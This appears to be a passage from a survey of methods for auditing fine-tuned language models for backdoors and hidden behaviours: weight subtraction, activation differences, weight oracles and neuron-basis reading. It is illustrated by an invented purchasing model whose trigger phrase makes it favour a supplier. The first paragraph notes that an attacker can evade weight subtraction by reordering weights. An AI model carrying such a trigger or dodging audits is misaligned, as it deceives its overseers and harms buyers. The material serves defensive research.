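The method requires the base model. Without it, an auditor can decompose the fine-tuned weights directly, but most of what they contain has nothing to do with fine-tuning. On the same five poisoned models, with the threshold set to allow about 10% false alarms, this caught every triggered prompt for two models but about 7% for another, which is no better than flagging at random. Someone who knows about the subtraction method can also evade it by reordering the model's weights so that they no longer line up with the base model's, though the difference between the two sets of weights would then be suspiciously large. If the base model already has the fault, subtracting its weights removes the evidence of that fault.

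An auditor can set the normal range using ordinary chat, which is easy to get. But the range reflects only what that chat contains, and WeightWatch raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. For the invented purchasing model, it might flag the first letter containing "as agreed in Tromsø" even if nobody had thought of the phrase. The alarm wouldn't identify which words mattered or show that the recommendation was unfair. If the auditor dismissed it, the range would widen, and WeightWatch could miss the next such letter.

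Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find out what fine-tuning had taught three ordinary public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They again needed text for this, so they ran a million chats through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten chats from each end in at most ten words. Dictionary features are labelled using the same procedure, and the researchers say it can find only behaviours present in the chats.

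It did reveal that Qwen often uses emoji, which the researchers believe nobody had documented. Emoji appeared in 26 of the labels for Qwen and in one or two each for OLMo and Llama. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that might suit an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. About one example in a thousand in OLMo's public fine-tuning data concerned Midjourney. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the same data, but none of OLMo's labels mentioned it.

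Labels can also hide what a direction does. For one Llama direction, two of the ten chats were about Chinese political doctrine, including the most extreme one. The other eight were about unrelated topics such as programming and a Japanese menu. The ten-word label mentioned only text that breaks off mid-sentence, so an auditor reading the labels would have missed the politics.

### Differences that show on unrelated text

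Comparing the activations of two versions takes some text, but in certain models almost any text will do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

δⱼ = average over texts of [x′ⱼ − xⱼ]

where xⱼ is the original model's activation on token j, at the middle layer, and x′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's. They had two main ways to interpret δⱼ. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and noted which tokens came out. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. One model had learned from risky financial advice. When the researchers did this while it was writing a joke about a barista and a quantum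 physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad aim of fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent with no access to the differences managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on the details. The first scored at least 4 out of 5, which required getting some details right, for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

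Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. For these, the agent got credit for the broad aim if it named the topic, such as cake baking. Even the topic alone is useful, because an auditor needs it to choose training text or write red-team prompts. Here the agent got the topic from unrelated web text.

Unfortunately, the traces seem to come largely from how researchers build test models. When every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along δⱼ with the original model's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. The constant signal therefore helped on the narrow data and mostly hurt elsewhere, as expected from overfitting.

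Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Adding even 4,000 ordinary texts to the original 40,000 documents weakened them considerably, and with 40,000 added, none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may be due to weaker behaviour rather than better concealment. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

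Successes on models trained with synthetic documents therefore probably overstate what an auditor would find in a commercial model. This may apply to the AuditBench model that is sceptical of AI regulation, whose dictionary features revealed this scepticism on generic prompts. Averaging also favours behaviours that the model represents all the time, so a backdoor that changes nothing until its trigger appears would add little to δⱼ.

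### Asking a language model about the weights

Both methods need two versions of the model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network from its weights alone, without using a base model or running any input through the network. They were motivated partly by earlier work showing that someone can build a backdoor that no efficient search over inputs will trigger.

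The oracle is a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. A learned layer converts each row of the target network's matrices into an input the language model can process like a word, tagged with the matrix it came from. The oracle then receives a question, such as whether the network has dead neurons or whether one pathway dominates its attention. Its training set contained about 4,400 small networks. None had a backdoor, but many had deliberate, harmless defects such as noisy weights or amplified matrices.

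Kabra and colleagues then tested the oracle on 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 questions into one score. When the trigger was always the first token, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 (guessing gives 0.5). In a test with four kinds of backdoor, it was 0.81 overall. The table compares the oracle's result in that mixed test with that of the researchers' best hand-designed detector, which measures the attention matrices that such backdoors usually change.

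| Kind of backdoor | Hand-designed detector | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger at the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, but trained to look normal to the detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Very weak backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle's advantage is that it still works when the attacker does something the detector's designer didn't expect, which helps an auditor who doesn't know the danger. But choosing the defects to train it on still involves some foreknowledge. One of them made a particular token push the network towards a particular class wherever it appeared. This is quite close to a backdoor, and the researchers acknowledge that it is the closest to one in the training set.

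The method is a long way from use on real models. The target networks had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and all the triggers were single tokens. Feeding in whole matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million weights. At the setting that caught 94% of backdoors, the oracle flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, an auditor screening 10,000 would get 94 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. A correct alarm wouldn't reveal the trigger or what it does, so the auditor would still have to look for both.

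Kabra and colleagues had first taught a similar model to calculate a small network's output, again from its weights. With ordinary code doing part of the calculation, the model was 99% accurate on new networks. Starting the oracle from this model made it worse at detecting backdoors overall (0.73 instead of 0.81), although it improved on triggers at the first position. The questions were mostly about statistical oddities in the weights, and being able to calculate a network's output did not help much with those.

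### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Another option is to skip the dictionary and read the model's own neurons. The relevant ones are the hidden units of each layer's MLP. In most current models, the MLP adds

Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

to the activation, where aᵢ(x) is the strength of neuron i on this token and wᵢ is a fixed direction, one column of the MLP's output matrix. The formula resembles a dictionary's, except that the strengths can be negative and the sum is exact. Nobody has to learn the directions from a body of text, so none can be missing because the text seldom contained a concept. The sum leaves out what attention adds, however.

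Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several recent studies dispute that they do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% have two related functions. Cammarata's essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts.

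Work at Anthropic gives some independent support to Cammarata's claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can still serve different purposes on different inputs.

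There are also many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a large model would need a way to choose which ones to read.

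Rare concepts may be a problem for neurons as well. Cammarata found that image networks with less capacity had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If language models behave similarly, a neuron might cover favouritism in general, and nothing in its label would point to Halden. An auditor can enlarge a dictionary but cannot change the model's neurons.

Describing a neuron still takes text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. If the labelling text didn't mention tornadoes, the label would just be "Colorado". In response to both pieces, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is partly meant to predict problems before they occur in use. A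 label that fits familiar text is of limited help in predicting them. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no labelling text, but they still need prompts.

The output side of a neuron is easier to read, because wᵢ is in the weights. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a Llama neuron that promotes the token "John" both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts asking who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. An auditor can find the name by looking at the output side, but can't learn from it when the neuron is active.

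*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, combines this with a comparison between each neuron of a fine-tuned model and the same neuron in its base model. It reports that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. The test models include some with backdoors and some with emergent misalignment, so the warning about narrow fine-tuning may apply here too. The researchers also choose neurons partly by the passages that activate them most. In the purchasing model, a neuron that had come to promote "Halden" might stand out in such a comparison before anyone had collected any purchasing conversations. Finding out that the Tromsø phrase activates it would be harder, since no ordinary passage contains the phrase.
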